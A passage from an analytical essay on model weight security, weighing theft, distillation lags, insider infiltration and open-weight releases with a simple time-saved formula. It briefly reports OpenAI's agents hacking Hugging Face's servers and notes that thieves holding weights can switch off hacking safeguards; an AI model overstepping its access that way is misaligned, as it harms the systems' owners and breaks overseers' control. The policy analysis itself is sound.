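A thief who wants to earn money from the model, or to run thousands of copies as researchers, needs far more chips. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks OpenAI's chips and couldn't match its prices. The thief might instead sell the file to another country. Banerjee guesses it might sell for more than $100 million, but he isn't sure it has much financial value.

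Software matters less than chips after the first few months, because engineers can write it. But if the thief needs six months to get a complicated system working (*T*) and a distilled model would be good enough in five (*R*), the theft saves no time.

### Whether short lags make weight security pointless

Weight security may have little value if rivals are only a few months behind anyway. Under the formula, this holds for a model already on sale when the rival has its own chips and good engineers. With *R* at four months, *T* at three and *p* at 0.3, security gains nine days, and a company could easily lose more than that to the inconvenience of the security measures.

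The view is weaker when it treats the published lags as *R* for every purpose. The four-month figure is the time an open-weight model took to reach a similar average score on tests. *R* could be much longer for a state that needs the exact model, or one that reliably finds new flaws in software. The choice of tests can also change the estimate substantially. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at eight months, while DeepSeek's account put it at two.

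Brundage similarly thinks that people sometimes overstate what distillation can do, and that an attacker will sometimes still want the actual weights, for instance when the base model matters a lot. In early 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he noted that even if DeepSeek had partly distilled R1 from o1, R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

Kimi K3's results fit his argument, since it did well on general benchmarks but much worse at writing exploits. The Decoder suggests this is because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a student model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of them. The institutes had tested the American models with those safeguards switched off. A thief with the weights could switch them off too, and would get hacking skills that customers can't access. The Decoder's explanation is an inference,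 though, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that student models can learn a fair amount of hacking from harmless programming.

Brundage also expects that some weights will always merit strong protection, if not because of their cost, then because the model was trained on sensitive data or does sensitive work. He separates this from the question of whether a particular model deserves protection. A government can reasonably pay for better confidential computing even if today's chatbots don't need it, so that it is ready for models that do.

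That is a good argument for developing the technology, but a poor guide to how many months security will gain or how much slower a company should be willing to work. Brundage doesn't claim otherwise. He wants companies to adjust protection to how sensitive the model is, and hopes shared research will make protection cheaper.

### A model that only the company uses

The people who first asked for weight security cared most about protecting a very powerful, unreleased model. Customers can't distill such a model, and competitors may not know what it can do, or even that it exists. Competitors can still develop something similar, but to get this particular model they have to steal it or recruit an insider.

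Published estimates of the lag largely miss unreleased models. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test results, and it warns that leading developers don't always release their best models. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and another developer releases an open-weight model that matches it four months later. The measured lag would be four months, but the company had the capability seven months before the open-weight model was released. The other developer may also have held its model back before releasing it.

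Both *p* and *R* are likely to be higher in this case. A rival that would have caught up in seven months with the help of distillation might need 12 without it, and might try harder to steal something it can't buy. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and *R* from seven months to 12, while *T* stays at one month, the time saved rises from 1.8 months to 6.6. The figures are invented, but both changes increase the time saved.

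Keeping a model internal doesn't isolate it completely. Outside testers may have access, and employees may describe the model to friends at other companies. A developer may also train its public models on the internal model's answers, which gives customers a weaker version to copy.

AI Lab Watch, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, argues that theft would be especially harmful if the model greatly speeds up AI research, because a developer whose model can be stolen immediately can't slow down for safety without losing the race. It guesses that a model that makes a company's employees ten times faster would only triple the overall pace of progress, since research also depends on computing power.

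Suppose a rival would need six months to build such a model at the ordinary pace. If the rival can't steal the model, the leader has six months at triple speed, which equals 18 months of ordinary progress. If the rival steals it after one month, the leader gains only three months of ordinary progress before the rival can speed up too. The lead in calendar time is still six months without the theft and one month with it, as in the formula, but the leader makes three times as much progress in each of those months.

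This argument assumes that the thief can use the model as well as its owner. A rival with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies, and it also needs chips for the experiments those copies propose. Epoch AI thinks leaders may soon pull further ahead by running more of the best AIs on their own research. A stolen research model would therefore help a state with large data centers far more than one without them. But a tenth of a very large automated research staff could still be more than any rival has today.

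Strong security also doesn't slow the leader's domestic competitors. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest. If an American competitor will have a similar model in two months without stealing anything, keeping a foreign government out for a year doesn't give the developer a year to be careful. AI Lab Watch partly agrees. It thinks no company will adopt SL5 on its own because doing so would make it less competitive, so it wants companies to prepare for SL5 and call for all frontier developers to improve their security together. Its case is therefore strongest if the leading companies, or their government, can agree to use the extra time to be careful.

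Employees become a more important route as the others close. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated both, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence for the figure, and he may be inferring it from how little vetting he thinks the companies do. A spy on the staff may not have stolen anything. If Coxon's 90 percent were right and a third of such spies could get the weights out, *p* would be 0.3. Limiting access and requiring approval by several people would reduce the share of spies who could get the weights out, even if nobody could change the chance of infiltration.

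### When anyone can download the student

A developer can control how far a distilled model spreads by keeping its weights private. If the weights are published, the capability also reaches people who could never have trained a model or broken into Anthropic. For those people, *R* is the time until somebody publishes a good enough model. Protecting the teacher's weights keeps the capability from them until then but does little afterward, except where the student is still much worse than the teacher.

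A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft would narrow the leader's advantage over one rival. When a follower publishes a model, everyone can use it at once, and nobody can undo the release. For someone worried about terrorists, the publication of a distilled model 80 percent as useful as the original could be worse than the secret theft of the original. A thief could also publish the stolen model, which would do both harms, and everyone would then get it sooner by the full open-weight lag.

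AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much as Pilz and colleagues had suggested. But security fixes protect people only once they install them, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

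Open weights can also help defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly for this reason. The Hugging Face case is a good example, but it would have been less persuasive if the closed models' developers had exempted the defenders in time.

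How long a capability stays out of general reach thus depends heavily on whether a few followers publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that companies change their minds: Baidu moved toward open weights after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving the other way. If the best followers stopped publishing, groups without the means to train a model would have to wait much longer or steal one. They could steal from a follower instead of the leader, since a follower's model would do nearly as well and the follower may guard it much less carefully.
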